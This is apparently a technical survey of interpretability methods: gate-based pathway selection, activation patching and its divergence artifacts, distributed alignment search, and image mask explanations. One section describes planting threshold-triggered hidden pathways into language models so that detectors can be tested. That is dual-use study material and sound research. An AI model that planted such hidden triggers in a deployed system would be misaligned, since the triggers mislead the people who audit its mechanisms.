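When all gates started at 1, as Wang and colleagues had set them, about 8% of the units that the method kept in VGG-16 had been dead. Khakzar and colleagues found that the pathways ended up further from the originally active units when the gates started at random values between 0 and 1. They also selected pathways by ranking units by their contribution to the output, and these overlapped far more with the pathways from a start at 1 than with those from random starts. They think this explains why Wang and colleagues obtained meaningful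 pathways, although the 2018 paper doesn't discuss the starting value. Khakzar and colleagues also note that different pruning methods select pathways that do not overlap, so the objective has many solutions and which one is found depends on the search.

The five-unit network shows how the starting value can decide the result. With a gate $g$ on every unit, the output is

$$y = g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + 1.5\,g_c\,\text{ReLU}(2g_a - g_1 - g_2 - g_3).$$

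If all gates start at 1, $c$ is inactive, so neither $g_a$ nor $g_c$ affects the output. The penalty moves both towards zero while the loss holds the three $b$ gates close to 1, so the search ends on the true route.

When every gate starts at a random value between 0 and 1, $c$ is active from the start in about 27% of draws. In a third of those (9% of all draws), $g_c$ is also above two thirds, so each $b$ unit takes away more from the output through $c$ than it adds directly. The output is still below 3, so gradient descent closes the $b$ gates to raise it and opens $g_a$ and $g_c$ further. With a small penalty, all these runs end on the false route.

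In this example, starting at 1 gives the right explanation only because gradient descent misses the lower-loss solution. A search that tried many starting points and kept the result with the lowest loss would return $a$ and $c$. Starting at 1 is therefore useful, but it is a weak safeguard. The bound that Wagner and colleagues place on activations is stricter, because it forbids dead units from becoming active at all.

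### What the selected units respond to

Khakzar and colleagues also used feature visualisation to examine what the pathways encode. This technique generates an image that maximises the network's response, using gradient descent on the pixels. Without safeguards it tends to produce adversarial patterns, so they added some that keep the image natural-looking.

For a photograph of figs, the unrestricted network gave an image with general features of the class "fig". Restricting the network to the units that had been active gave an image that resembled the photograph itself. When only 2% of the units were kept, the pathways chosen by contribution still gave an image of the figs, but those from the pruning objective gave images that looked like noise, except for distillation guided routing initialized at 1.

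In a second test, each method ranked the units in the last convolutional layer for a picture of a bird. Selection by contribution put a unit that responds to the bird's eye first, and routing with gates that start at 1 put one related to feathers first. The top units from the other pruning methods had no visible connection to the picture.

These images agree with the counts of dead units, but they are weaker evidence because, unlike the counts, they depend on how a person interprets them. Khakzar and colleagues judged a few examples by eye, and the sparse images of Carter and colleagues show that a pattern can look meaningless to a person and still carry information that a classifier uses.

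### Selecting units by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues instead propose ranking units by how much each contributes to the original output and keeping those at the top. They use two scores. The first is the estimate $|a_j\,\partial\Phi/\partial a_j|$ from the greedy algorithm, but computed only once, on the full network. The second is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient as activations scale up from zero to their original values (they use 50 steps), then multiplies that average by the activation. Both scores are zero for a dead unit, so neither method selects dead units if the cut-off is above zero.

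Khakzar and colleagues also change what happens to the units outside the pathway. Pruning sets these units to zero, which allows dead units to become active. Freezing them at their original values instead keeps every unit's activation the same, but the frozen units pass no gradient back. Khakzar and colleagues prove that this restricted network is linear in some neighbourhood of the image, so its gradient with respect to the pixels is stable there and can serve as a map of important pixels.

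To test these maps, they removed the pixels that a map ranked highest, retrained the network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. If the map ranks the important pixels highest, accuracy should fall sharply, so a lower area under the accuracy curve is better. On CIFAR-10 this area was 0.741 for integrated gradients on the pixels and 0.574 for the pathway map based on integrated gradients. Grad-CAM, an established method that builds heatmaps from the last convolutional layer, reached 0.584. The test supports the pixel maps directly but the choice of units only indirectly.

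Selection by contribution also treats a zero activation as the absence of evidence, even though a unit's inactivity can affect the prediction. Suppose a unit detects wheels and has a large negative weight for the class "boat". On a picture of a boat, the unit is inactive and scores zero, yet the absence of wheels may be part of why the network predicts "boat". Whether that unit belongs in the explanation depends on the baseline, and Khakzar and colleagues state their lemma only for a baseline of zero.

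Scores for single units are also poor predictors of the units' joint effect. In the five-unit network, each $b$ unit scores 1, but removing all three leaves the output unchanged. Someone who checked the explanation by deleting the selected units would wrongly conclude that they don't matter.

*On Model Explanations with Transferable Neural Pathways* (2023) objects more generally that existing pathway methods compute importance scores and then prune neurons to a global sparsity level, so they resemble model compression and do too little for interpretability. This description fits selection by contribution, where the researcher chooses the share of units to keep. Khakzar and colleagues kept 10% in VGG-16 and 30% in ResNet-50 for most experiments, but nothing in the scores indicates that a pathway ends at those percentages.

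### Harmless and harmful divergence

Gates are one of several ways to explain a network by changing its activations. Another is activation patching, in which researchers replace some of the activations on one input with their values on another and observe the output. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) ask how often such changes take the network outside its natural states and when this invalidates the conclusion. They call an activation vector divergent if it lies outside the set of vectors that natural inputs of the intended class produce.

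Divergence from natural activations is hard to avoid, even when each coordinate has an ordinary value. Suppose the natural vectors of a class fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc, about $1.41r$ from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that every shape except an axis-aligned box contains a pair of vectors that produces such an outlier. They also tested three common methods on real networks, and each method's altered activations lay further from the natural ones than natural activations lie from each other.

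Many of these changes do no harm. For a function $\psi$, which can stand for all the remaining layers, and a set $X$ of natural vectors, Grant and colleagues define the behavioural null-space as

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x+v) = \psi(x)\ \text{for all}\ x\in X\}.$$

Adding such a $v$ does not change the output. For example, if the later layers use only the sign of a value, replacing 0.3 with 5 leaves the output the same. But $v$ may still change the steps inside $\psi$, so a claim about those steps can be wrong even when a claim about the output is right. Grant and colleagues therefore treat harm as relative to the claim that an experiment is meant to support.

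Harmful divergence activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or sub-circuit that is inactive on natural inputs in a given context but influences the output under the intervention. In the five-unit network, closing the gate on $a$ is harmless and leaves the output at 3. Closing the gates on all three $b$ units also leaves the output at 3, but it opens a hidden pathway through $c$. A researcher therefore can't tell from the unchanged output whether a hidden pathway has opened.

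A unit counts as dead here if it is inactive on one particular image, though it may well be active on other images of the same class. If a gate activates the unit, the resulting signal does not come from this image, but the unit's value may be normal for the class.

### A hidden pathway in mean-difference patching

Hidden pathways do not require an optimiser. Grant and colleagues show this with mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two classes' average activations to an input from one of them. Their example has three units that read a vector $h$:

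$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),$$
$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5),\qquad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

The network predicts class A if the sum of the three units is positive. Class A has two natural vectors, $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, which activate $u_1$ and $u_2$ respectively. The two natural vectors of class B, $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, activate none of the units, so no natural vector activates $u_3$.

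The difference between the class averages is $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5)$. Adding it to the first B vector gives $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1,\ -0.5)$. Units $u_1$ and $u_2$ stay at zero, but $u_3$ rises to 0.5 and the prediction changes to A. This change comes from a unit that class A never uses, even though it appears to confirm that the researcher has found the direction for class A. Adding the difference to the second B vector also changes the prediction to A, but through $u_1$, which class A uses.

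Grant and colleagues then move the patched vector to the nearest blend of natural A vectors. The network no longer predicts A, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused the effect. The example doesn't fully support this, because the correction also cancels the effect in the second case, where no hidden unit was involved. Both patched vectors move to the same point, $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1,\ 0)$, halfway between the two natural A vectors, and the network gives that point a score of zero. An average of natural activations can itself be a state that the network never reaches.

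A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a context value that raises the score for C. With the patch, the model outputs A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the patch, the model can't output C when the value is below 1. An experiment that used only low context values would miss this change, and testing every context is infeasible.

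### Training interventions to stay close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues propose an extra loss for distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns which directions in activation space encode a variable. DAS swaps the values along these directions between two inputs. It adjusts the directions by gradient descent until the network gives the answer expected if the variable had changed. Like gate learning, this search rewards the right output.

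The additional loss compares the altered vector $\hat h$ with a target $h_{CL}$, the average of natural vectors that have the variable values the swap should have produced:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac12\,\|\hat h - h_{CL}\|^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h_{CL}).$$

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this loss brought the altered activations closer to the natural ones without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. On synthetic data with ten classes, a version of the loss that applies only to the learned directions cut the distance between the altered and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007. The learned directions also transferred better to classes that the search had not used.

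Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller divergence does not guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. The loss penalises both harmless and harmful changes, and they leave open how to tell them apart.

### The dispute over learned subspaces

DAS can also find a direction that works for the wrong reason, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). Grant and colleagues describe the effect as coming from an interaction between the null-space and "dormant" subspaces, which do not vary across natural inputs but do affect the output.

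A vector with two coordinates can reproduce the effect. The first coordinate is −1 for "he" sentences and +1 for "she" sentences, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 on natural inputs, and the output is twice its value. Swapping either coordinate alone doesn't change the output, because the output doesn't depend on the first and the second is the same in every input. But swapping along the diagonal between them, with $(-1, 0)$ as the target and $(1, 0)$ as the source, moves the target to $(0, 1)$ and raises the output from 0 to 2. This changes the answer in the expected direction, so a search that optimizes for this change will select the diagonal, even though the network never used either coordinate to tell "he" from "she".

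According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026), Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed in a 2024 reply how often such cases arise in practice. The construction proves that the illusion is possible, so the disagreement is mainly about frequency. Settling it requires a way to recognise a harmful intervention in a real network, where nobody knows the true mechanism in advance.

### Planting hidden pathways to test detectors

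Liu and Chen get around this by adding hidden pathways to existing language models. They used four models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters and two tasks: choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Each pathway unit computes

$$\text{ReLU}(u\cdot\tilde x - t),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the input to a later layer, $u$ a chosen direction, and $t$ a threshold slightly above the highest value of $u\cdot\tilde x$ on any test sentence. The unit is therefore inactive on all of them, and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that pushes the activations past the threshold makes it active. Liu and Chen can then switch the pathways off and see whether the answer flips. If it does, they count the intervention as a wrong-mechanism success.

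Three kinds of pathway give individual units values that natural inputs never produce. A fourth kind, called in-range, spreads its signal over 128 existing neurons and keeps each within its normal range, so only the combination of values is abnormal.

An obvious detector measures how far the altered activations lie from natural ones at the point of the intervention. Liu and Chen scored detectors by the probability that the detector rates a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. On the "he" or "she" task, the distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activations can trigger a planted pathway, while switching the answer through the natural mechanism often takes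 a larger one.

Their own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, instead records the range of each neuron in the later layers on natural inputs that lead to the same answer. It then repeats the intervention while holding each of these neurons within its range, and measures how much of the margin between the two answers disappears. In the five-unit network, if natural inputs never activate $c$, this would hold $c$ at zero and reduce the output of the false route from 3 to 0.

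The detector scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on pathways that were visible in single units. These cases favour the detector because they contain the abnormality it is designed to detect, and Liu and Chen treat them as a sanity check. On in-range pathways, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A variant that first moves the later activations towards combinations found on natural inputs scored 0.73 to 0.85 in most of these tests, but only 0.48 for Qwen2.5-7B on the "he" or "she" task.

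The results also vary between runs. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 experiment with the same code on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and one detector's score changed by 0.21.

### How often an optimiser uses a hidden pathway

The DAS experiments are the closest to learned gates, because DAS also uses an optimiser that searches for any change that gives the right output. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the models with planted pathways. The table gives the share of DAS's successes in which these pathways supplied more than half of the margin. "Visible" covers the three kinds of pathway that show up in single units.

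| Model | "He" or "she", visible | "He" or "she", in-range | "Is" or "are", visible | "Is" or "are", in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 17% | 0–7% | 7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 16% | 17–26% | 18% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 6% | 46–47% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 25% | 47–76% | 38% |

Liu and Chen attribute GPT-2's low rates on "is" or "are" to a strong natural signal, which leaves less room for a planted pathway to improve the search's result. Similarly, the false route in the five-unit network wins only because it incurs a smaller penalty. The rates in the table depend on how strong Liu and Chen made the pathways, so they can't be used as estimates for ordinary models.

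For GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a penalty on unnatural activations in the later layers. On the "he" or "she" task with visible pathways, the penalty reduced the share of successes that used planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they then barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal, the penalty made successes rarer, but at least 92% of the remaining ones still used the planted pathways. A penalty on unnatural activations may not prevent the search from finding a false route if the true one is unavailable.

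Liu and Chen also looked for hidden pathways in the unmodified models, which bears on the dispute over how common they are. With standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons outside their natural range. In Pythia-6.9B, they barred DAS from using the direction it had found earlier and the main direction of variation. DAS still changed the answer in 24% to 33% of cases, and none of these 2,232 successes depended on out-of-range neurons. Liu and Chen consider this consistent with a genuine signal spread over more than a few directions, and cite Wu and colleagues on this point.

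Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, with 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task depending on neurons outside their natural range under the same restriction. Liu and Chen call these 49 cases candidates because later layers may compensate when the detector holds neurons within their range, which can exaggerate the dependence.

The low rates elsewhere are evidence that hidden pathways of the visible kind are uncommon, at least on simple tasks in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They provide almost no evidence about in-range pathways. In the models with planted pathways, the same check detected 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. The check also leaves out pathways that run through attention, the mechanism that moves information between words.

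## Do smoother, coarser or shared masks prevent artifacts?

The optimised mask in the 10,000-pixel example could follow the sign of every weight because its values could differ between neighbouring pixels. A mask that must vary smoothly or consist of a few large blocks can't do this. Fong and Vedaldi proposed such restrictions along with their first examples of artifacts. They argue that a mask adapted to an artifact does not represent a natural change to the image, and that an explanation should not rely on the details of a single mask.

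### Total variation, upsampling and jitter

Their full objective for the deletion game adds a penalty on roughness and a random shift:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]}\ \lambda_1\sum_u (1-m_u) + \lambda_2\sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(e_\tau)\big].$$

The first sum is the size penalty from before. The second is the total variation of the mask, which is the sum of the differences between each mask value and its neighbours to the right and below, with each difference raised to the power $\beta$. In the last term, $e_\tau$ is the masked image after a random shift $\tau$, so the optimiser lowers the average score over several shifts. Fong and Vedaldi enlarge their 28-by-28 mask eightfold, then smooth it with a Gaussian blur of width 5.

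Their default settings are $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$, $\lambda_2 = 10^{-2}$, $\beta = 3$ and shifts of 0 to 3 pixels, with blur as the fill. The search starts from the smallest circular hole in the centre of the picture that lowers the score 99% as much as blurring the whole picture would.

The exponent $\beta$ determines how well the roughness penalty works against faint patterns. Suppose the weights in the 10,000-pixel example alternate in a chessboard pattern on a 100-by-100 picture. Each of the 19,800 pairs of neighbours then contains one positive and one negative weight. Without a roughness penalty, the deletion game lowered the probability from 0.50 to 0.01 by fading the positive pixels by about 9%. The table shows where the search ends if the penalty applies to every pixel, with a weight of 0.01.

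| Exponent $\beta$ | Fading of positive pixels | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.05 |

With the default exponent of 3, most of the artifact remains. A difference of 0.05 cubed is only 0.000125, so a 5% pattern across the whole picture adds 2.5 to the total variation, while a sharp-edged hole of 16 by 16 pixels adds 64. The high exponent mainly softens the edges of holes, because a drop from 1 to 0 in five equal steps adds 0.04 instead of 1.

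The published artifacts fit this calculation. Fong and Vedaldi list a roughness penalty for both the run that produced swirls on the cup and the run that produced marks in the sky, with the default weight and exponent for the sky. They don't state whether either run also used upsampling and jitter.

Upsampling is a stronger restriction because it removes the freedom to draw fine patterns at all. Suppose one mask value controls a block of 2 by 2 pixels, two with a weight of +0.01 and two with −0.01. Dimming the block by a fraction $d$ changes the score by

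$$-d\,(0.01 + 0.01 - 0.01 - 0.01) = 0.$$

The gradient for the block is also zero, so the optimiser has no reason to dim any block, and the probability stays at 0.50.

This exact cancellation depends on the chessboard layout. If positive and negative weights were placed at random, some blocks would contain more of one sign than the other. A mask with one value per pixel can remove up to 50 points of support. With 2-by-2 blocks the limit would be about 19 points, and with 8-by-8 blocks about 5. With 8-by-8 blocks, the mask that lowers the score by 2.5 points with the smallest size penalty completely removes the most useful 12% of the blocks. Its penalty is about five times that of the fine pattern. A coarse mask therefore increases the size penalty of an artifact and makes it easier to see, but doesn't rule it out.

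Jitter works against patterns that need exact alignment. If the mask in the chessboard example moves sideways by one pixel, it dims the negative pixels instead of the positive ones, and the probability becomes 0.92 instead of 0.08. The probability averages 0.50 over even and odd shifts, so the pattern has no advantage. The mask must move relative to the network's weights for this to work. The objective above shifts the picture under a fixed mask, which would have no effect on a uniform picture like this one. Fong and Vedaldi, however, describe shifting the mask in their settings. Shifts of up to 3 pixels also do little against much wider patterns.

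Fong and Vedaldi checked whether their restricted masks still depended on fine structure. They blurred the finished masks further, made them all-or-nothing, and applied them to 5,000 images with each of their three fills. The class scores fell quickly even with the constant and noise fills, which the search had not used. This is good evidence that the effect comes from the region rather than from a fine pattern inside it, although masking a large enough region would lower almost any score. In a separate test, the boxes drawn around their masks were smaller on average than the other methods' boxes for the same drop in score.

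### A fixed area instead of tuned weights

These restrictions add settings that someone has to choose. The weight on the mask's size was $10^{-5}$ for the cup, $10^{-4}$ by default and $10^{-3}$ for locating objects. Fong and colleagues object that the score, the area and the roughness are not commensurate, so it is unclear what trade-off the objective makes or how to compare masks made with different weights. They therefore fix the area and the smoothness in advance and optimise only the score:

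$$m_a = \arg\max_{m\in\mathcal{M},\ \sum_u m_u = aN} f_c(e).$$

Here $N$ is the number of pixels, $a$ is the share of the picture to keep, and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of sufficiently smooth masks. They solve this for areas from 5% to 80% and select the smallest mask whose score reaches that of the full picture. They call this mask an extremal perturbation because no smaller mask in the set should reach that score. A gradient search can't guarantee this, since it may miss a better mask.

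To enforce the area, they sort all mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with a target $r_a$, which consists of $(1-a)N$ zeros followed by $aN$ ones:

$$R_a(m) = \|\text{sort}(m) - r_a\|^2.$$

For ten pixels and an area of 20%, the target is eight zeros and two ones. A mask with the value 0.2 everywhere has the right sum, but its loss is 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.6. Only a mask with two ones and eight zeros has zero loss. The loss therefore pushes the values towards 0 and 1 as well as fixing their sum.

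The area loss blocks faint patterns directly. A mask that dims 5,000 of 10,000 pixels by 5% keeps the equivalent of 9,750 pixels. If the target area is 9,750 pixels, the mask's loss is still 237.5 because it contains no zeros. Fong and colleagues multiply the loss by 300 at first and by 1,200 at the end, so the penalty for such a mask would always outweigh its benefit. But removing 250 scattered pixels completely would reduce the area loss to zero, so the method still needs a separate smoothness constraint.

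Ordinary smoothing replaces each value with an average of its surroundings, which turns an isolated 1 into a much smaller number and works against the area loss. Fong and colleagues use a max-convolution instead:

$$m(u) = \max_v\ k(u-v)\,\bar m(v),$$

where $\bar m$ is the mask that the optimiser adjusts and $k$ is a small bump with a height of 1 at its centre. Each value in $\bar m$ places a bump of that height on the picture, and the final mask follows the highest bump at every point. A value of 1 therefore stays at 1. They also prove that if the bump never changes by more than $K$ per pixel, neither does the final mask. The reason is that every scaled bump is at most as steep as the original, and taking the maximum of several such bumps can't create a steeper slope.

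The bump is flat in the middle, so any pixel with the value 1 belongs to a small disc of ones, which rules out a chessboard pattern. The proof covers the exact maximum, but in practice the method uses a smooth approximation so that the gradient reaches more mask values.

The optimiser no longer has to balance size and smoothness against the score, and the weight on the area loss hardly matters once it is large enough. Users still have to choose settings such as the width of the bump, the strength of the blur and the list of areas. For COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, Fong and colleagues used areas from 1.8% to 10% because its objects are smaller.

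The pointing game counts how often the highest point of a heatmap lies on a labelled object. With VGG16 on PASCAL VOC, extremal perturbations scored 88.0%, RISE 86.9% and Grad-CAM 86.6%. With ResNet50, Grad-CAM led with 90.4% to 88.9% for extremal perturbations. The 2017 masks were not competitive. The new masks land on objects more reliably than the 2017 masks, but this doesn't show that the network used those objects. If a network relied on the background, a faithful mask would score poorly.

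Smoothness has no obvious counterpart for gates, because the order of channels is arbitrary, whereas neighbouring pixels usually show the same thing. Fong and colleagues applied their area loss to the 528 channels of a middle layer in GoogLeNet, and in one example 25 channels were enough to match the original score. The area loss limits the number of open gates but doesn't prevent an abnormal combination of them.

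### One predictor for many inputs

Dabkowski and Gal found that a mask optimised for one image overfits to that image, and that only a large roughness penalty prevents adversarial artifacts. They trained a second network to produce the masks instead. Writing $e(m)$ for the image under mask $m$, its loss is

$$\lambda_1\,TV(m) + \lambda_2\,\overline{m} - \log f_c(e(m)) + \lambda_3\, f_c(e(1-m))^{\lambda_4}.$$

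$TV(m)$ is the total variation with an exponent of 2, and $\overline{m}$ is the average mask value. The third term rewards a region that is enough to identify the class, and the fourth penalises any evidence for the class left outside it. The masking network receives an image and a class, and learns from 250,000 images. In 30% of cases it receives a false class and only the area penalty applies, so it learns to return an empty mask for objects that aren't in the image. Each time, the fill is equally likely to be a blurred copy of the image or a random colour with noise.

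Sharing one masking network limits overfitting because the same weights have to produce masks for all the training images. A pattern that exploits the classifier's gradient on one image is of little use on another where the gradient is different. After training, the network also has no access to the classifier, so it can't search for a weakness on a new image. Dabkowski and Gal concede that the network could still learn adversarial masks in theory, but consider this difficult in practice.

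Sharing protects against weaknesses specific to one input, but not against those common to many. In the linear example, the model's weights are the same for every picture, so a masking network could learn once to dim the positive pixels slightly and would succeed on every bright picture.

Dabkowski and Gal report an object-localisation error of 36.9% for their masking network on GoogLeNet, compared with 43.1% for masks optimised separately for each image. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because the two methods also differ in their losses and fills. The masking network also contained a ResNet-50 already trained to recognise ImageNet objects, so it may outline an object well because it recognises the object itself. A version for CIFAR-10 started from random weights and still produced clear masks, but Dabkowski and Gal assessed these only by eye.

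De Cao and colleagues use a shared predictor to counter hindsight bias, in which a search keeps a single 8 although the network must have counted all the 8s and 1s. Their method, DiffMask, predicts the mask from the network's hidden states up to a chosen layer. It has no access to the final answer, so it can drop a digit only if those states already indicate that the digit is irrelevant. In the counting task, the correct explanation gives equal weight to every digit named in the question. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from this explanation, which is zero for a perfect match, was 0.00 for DiffMask and 0.27 for exhaustive search.

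The same difference appeared in a language model that answers questions about a text. The model should need both the question and the passage to say where the Broncos football team practised. Exhaustive search kept little more than the answer, because the model returns those words even when it receives nothing else. DiffMask gave a similar result without a shared predictor, but with one it kept the words of the question, the verb "practice" and the other names that could have been the answer.

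*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) provides a more direct comparison. A graph neural network passes messages along the edges between nodes, and the paper's method, GraphMask, learns which messages the network doesn't need. Deleting edges outright can make the network unstable, because its training data may not have included nodes with so few neighbours. GraphMask instead replaces each unneeded message with a learned vector. The predictor that chooses which messages to replace takes only the message and the two nodes it connects as input.

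In their test, several coloured edges lead to one central node, and the network predicts whether one colour is more frequent than another. The correct explanation contains all edges of both colours. Precision is the share of kept edges that are correct, recall is the share of correct edges that the method kept, and $F_1$ combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
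| Exhaustive search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer, which learns one mask per graph | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, optimised for each graph | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| GraphMask, shared predictor | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |

The two versions of GraphMask use the same kind of gates and the same objective, so the increase from 41.2 to 99.4 is strong evidence for the shared predictor. But the shared predictor also has no access to the prediction, and the experiment doesn't show whether this or the sharing matters more.

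The experiment also shows little about out-of-distribution artifacts. The separate search had a precision of 96.7%, so nearly all the edges it kept were relevant, but it left out most of the other relevant edges. An artifact would more likely appear as an irrelevant edge that the mask keeps. The experiment therefore supports sharing as a remedy for hindsight bias, but the evidence for it as a remedy for artifacts comes mainly from the images in Dabkowski and Gal.

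### What smoothness costs

A smooth mask can't show evidence finer than its resolution. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method produced no useful masks for very small objects, and attributed this to the penalties on size and roughness. In the pointing game on COCO, their masks hit the object in 37.5% of cases. Covering fixed regions one at a time and recording the drop in score hit it in 44.5%, and always pointing at the centre of the picture hit it in 27.9%.

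Kolek and colleagues criticise smooth masks for keeping too much. If the evidence is a thin line on a textured background, a smooth mask that keeps the line also keeps the texture around it, so a reader can't tell which of the two the classifier used. In a photograph of a child playing a harp, for example, a smooth region over the harp includes part of the child.

Using smooth masks also means assuming that the real evidence forms compact regions. If a network relies on scattered pixels, as Carter and colleagues concluded theirs did, a smooth mask will cover a broad patch and hide that reliance.

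### Masking contours instead of pixels

Kolek and colleagues drop the smoothness constraint and apply the mask to a different description of the image. A wavelet transform turns an image into coefficients, each of which measures how sharply the brightness changes at one place, on one scale and in one of three directions. Shearlets extend wavelets with long, thin shapes in many orientations, so a few of them can describe a whole contour. The method, ShearletX, multiplies the shearlet coefficients by a mask and converts the result back into an image. With $S$ for the shearlet transform, the objective is

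$$\max_m\ \mathbb{E}_u\Big[f_c\big(S^{-1}(m\cdot S(x) + (1-m)\cdot u)\big)\Big] - \lambda_1\|m\|_1 - \lambda_2\big\|S^{-1}(m\cdot S(x))\big\|_1.$$

The fill $u$ is random noise that matches the typical size of the coefficients at each scale and orientation, and each step averages over 16 noise samples. The second term favours masks that keep few coefficients. The third term limits the total brightness of the explanation, which removes the blurry patches left by CartoonX, an earlier wavelet-based method.

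The mask has 49 values for every pixel, or 3.2 million for a 256 by 256 image. This gives it far more freedom than an ordinary pixel mask, but each value can only weaken a shape that is already part of the image's description.

Kolek and colleagues prove that this cannot create new edges in a continuous image, meaning one with unlimited resolution. They represent edges by the wavefront set $WF$, which records every point where the image changes abruptly together with the direction of the change. For an image $x$ and its masked version $\hat x$, the theorem states

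$$WF(\hat x) \subset WF(x).$$

The proof uses the fact that, where the image has no edge in a given direction, the coefficients shrink faster than any power of the scale as the scale gets finer. Multiplying them by numbers between 0 and 1 cannot make them larger, so they still shrink at least as fast, and no edge can appear. A pixel mask has no such guarantee, because a mask with a sharp boundary creates an edge even in an image of a blank wall. A similar theorem holds for wavelets.

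Real images have a finest scale, so the theorem applies to them only approximately. The theorem also covers only the explanation without noise, but the optimiser scores images in which noise replaces the removed coefficients. Kolek and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on 500 ImageNet photographs, using their hallucination score to measure new edges.

| Method | Hallucination score | Class probability kept per unit of image information kept |
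|---|---|---|
| Pixel mask without smoothing | extremely high | highest by one of three measures |
| Smooth pixel mask, 20% of the area | very close to 0 | lower than ShearletX by all three measures |
| ShearletX | moderately above the smooth mask | high by all three measures |

The results were similar for smooth masks of 5% and 10% and for a second classifier. ShearletX had a few more artificial edges than the smooth masks on average, but its worst cases were far better than those of the unconstrained masks. A ShearletX mask takes about five times as long to compute as a smooth mask.

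The comparison supports the claim that ShearletX leaves out more of the image than a smooth mask while keeping the class. It is less clear that everything it keeps is real evidence. The unconstrained masks also had a high ratio by one measure, and the hallucination score detects invented evidence only if it consists of edges. The theorem, too, covers only edges. A single shearlet is a smooth ripple, so keeping one and removing its neighbours can leave a ripple that wasn't in the photograph, without adding an edge in the mathematical sense. Kolek and colleagues also report that ShearletX can distort colours when the original colour doesn't matter to the classifier.

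A mask can create a new shape from lines already in an image. In a photograph of clothes hangers that a network had misclassified as a crab, ShearletX kept the lines that resemble a crab. Kolek and colleagues interpret these lines as the crab that the classifier detected. They may well be right, because the network also predicted "crab" on the full photograph. However, the other lines could have lowered the crab score, and removing them makes the resemblance stronger than it was in the original.

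### Artifacts that remain under smooth masks

Smooth pixel masks can also strengthen a prediction by removing parts of the image. A smooth extremal perturbation selected the 15% of the porcupine picture that scored higher than the whole picture. Fong and colleagues found that in 98.45% of ImageNet images, the score never fell as the permitted area grew towards the area they selected. They conclude that networks usually add up evidence steadily. An optimiser that exploits artifacts could produce the same pattern, since a larger area gives it more pixels to use.

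The fill can introduce evidence through a smooth mask as easily as through a rough one. If a plain grey area makes GoogLeNet favour certain classes, a large grey hole with soft edges will too. A smooth mask can also draw shapes. If it may change by 0.1 per pixel, it can go from fully kept to fully removed within ten pixels, which is enough to draw a visible disc or band on a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. Such a shape could resemble an object, and smoothness alone doesn't determine whether it could support a class absent from the picture.

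## Can the original activations be used to block false evidence?

Smooth and coarse masks limit artifacts by giving up detail. FGVis (fine-grained visual explanations), a method by Wagner and colleagues, instead keeps one free mask value per pixel and colour channel, and restricts how the network may respond to the masked image. A neuron may be active on the masked image only if it was active on the original, and no more strongly. If each neuron indicates a feature, such as an edge or part of an object, at a particular place, the masked image can contain only features that the original had in the same place.

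### Bounds for every unit

Write $h(x)$ for a unit's activation on the original image and $h(e)$ for its activation on the masked image. Wagner and colleagues require

$$0\le h(e)\le h(x)\ \text{ if } h(x)\ge 0,\qquad h(x)\le h(e)\le 0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The mask can move a unit's value only towards zero, which Wagner and colleagues assume to be the value with the least information. A unit with a value of 3 on the photograph must stay between 0 and 3, and a unit at 0 must stay at 0. Some activation functions, such as the leaky ReLU, allow small negative values, and a unit at −0.5 must then stay between −0.5 and 0. The bounds apply to every layer with an activation function except the final classification layer.

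### From clipping to a gradient filter

A penalty in the loss could enforce the bounds, but someone would have to choose its weight. Another option is to add a layer after each activation function that clips the value:

$$\bar h = \min\big(b_u,\ \max(b_l,\ h(e))\big),\qquad b_u=\max(0,h(x)),\quad b_l=\min(0,h(x)).$$

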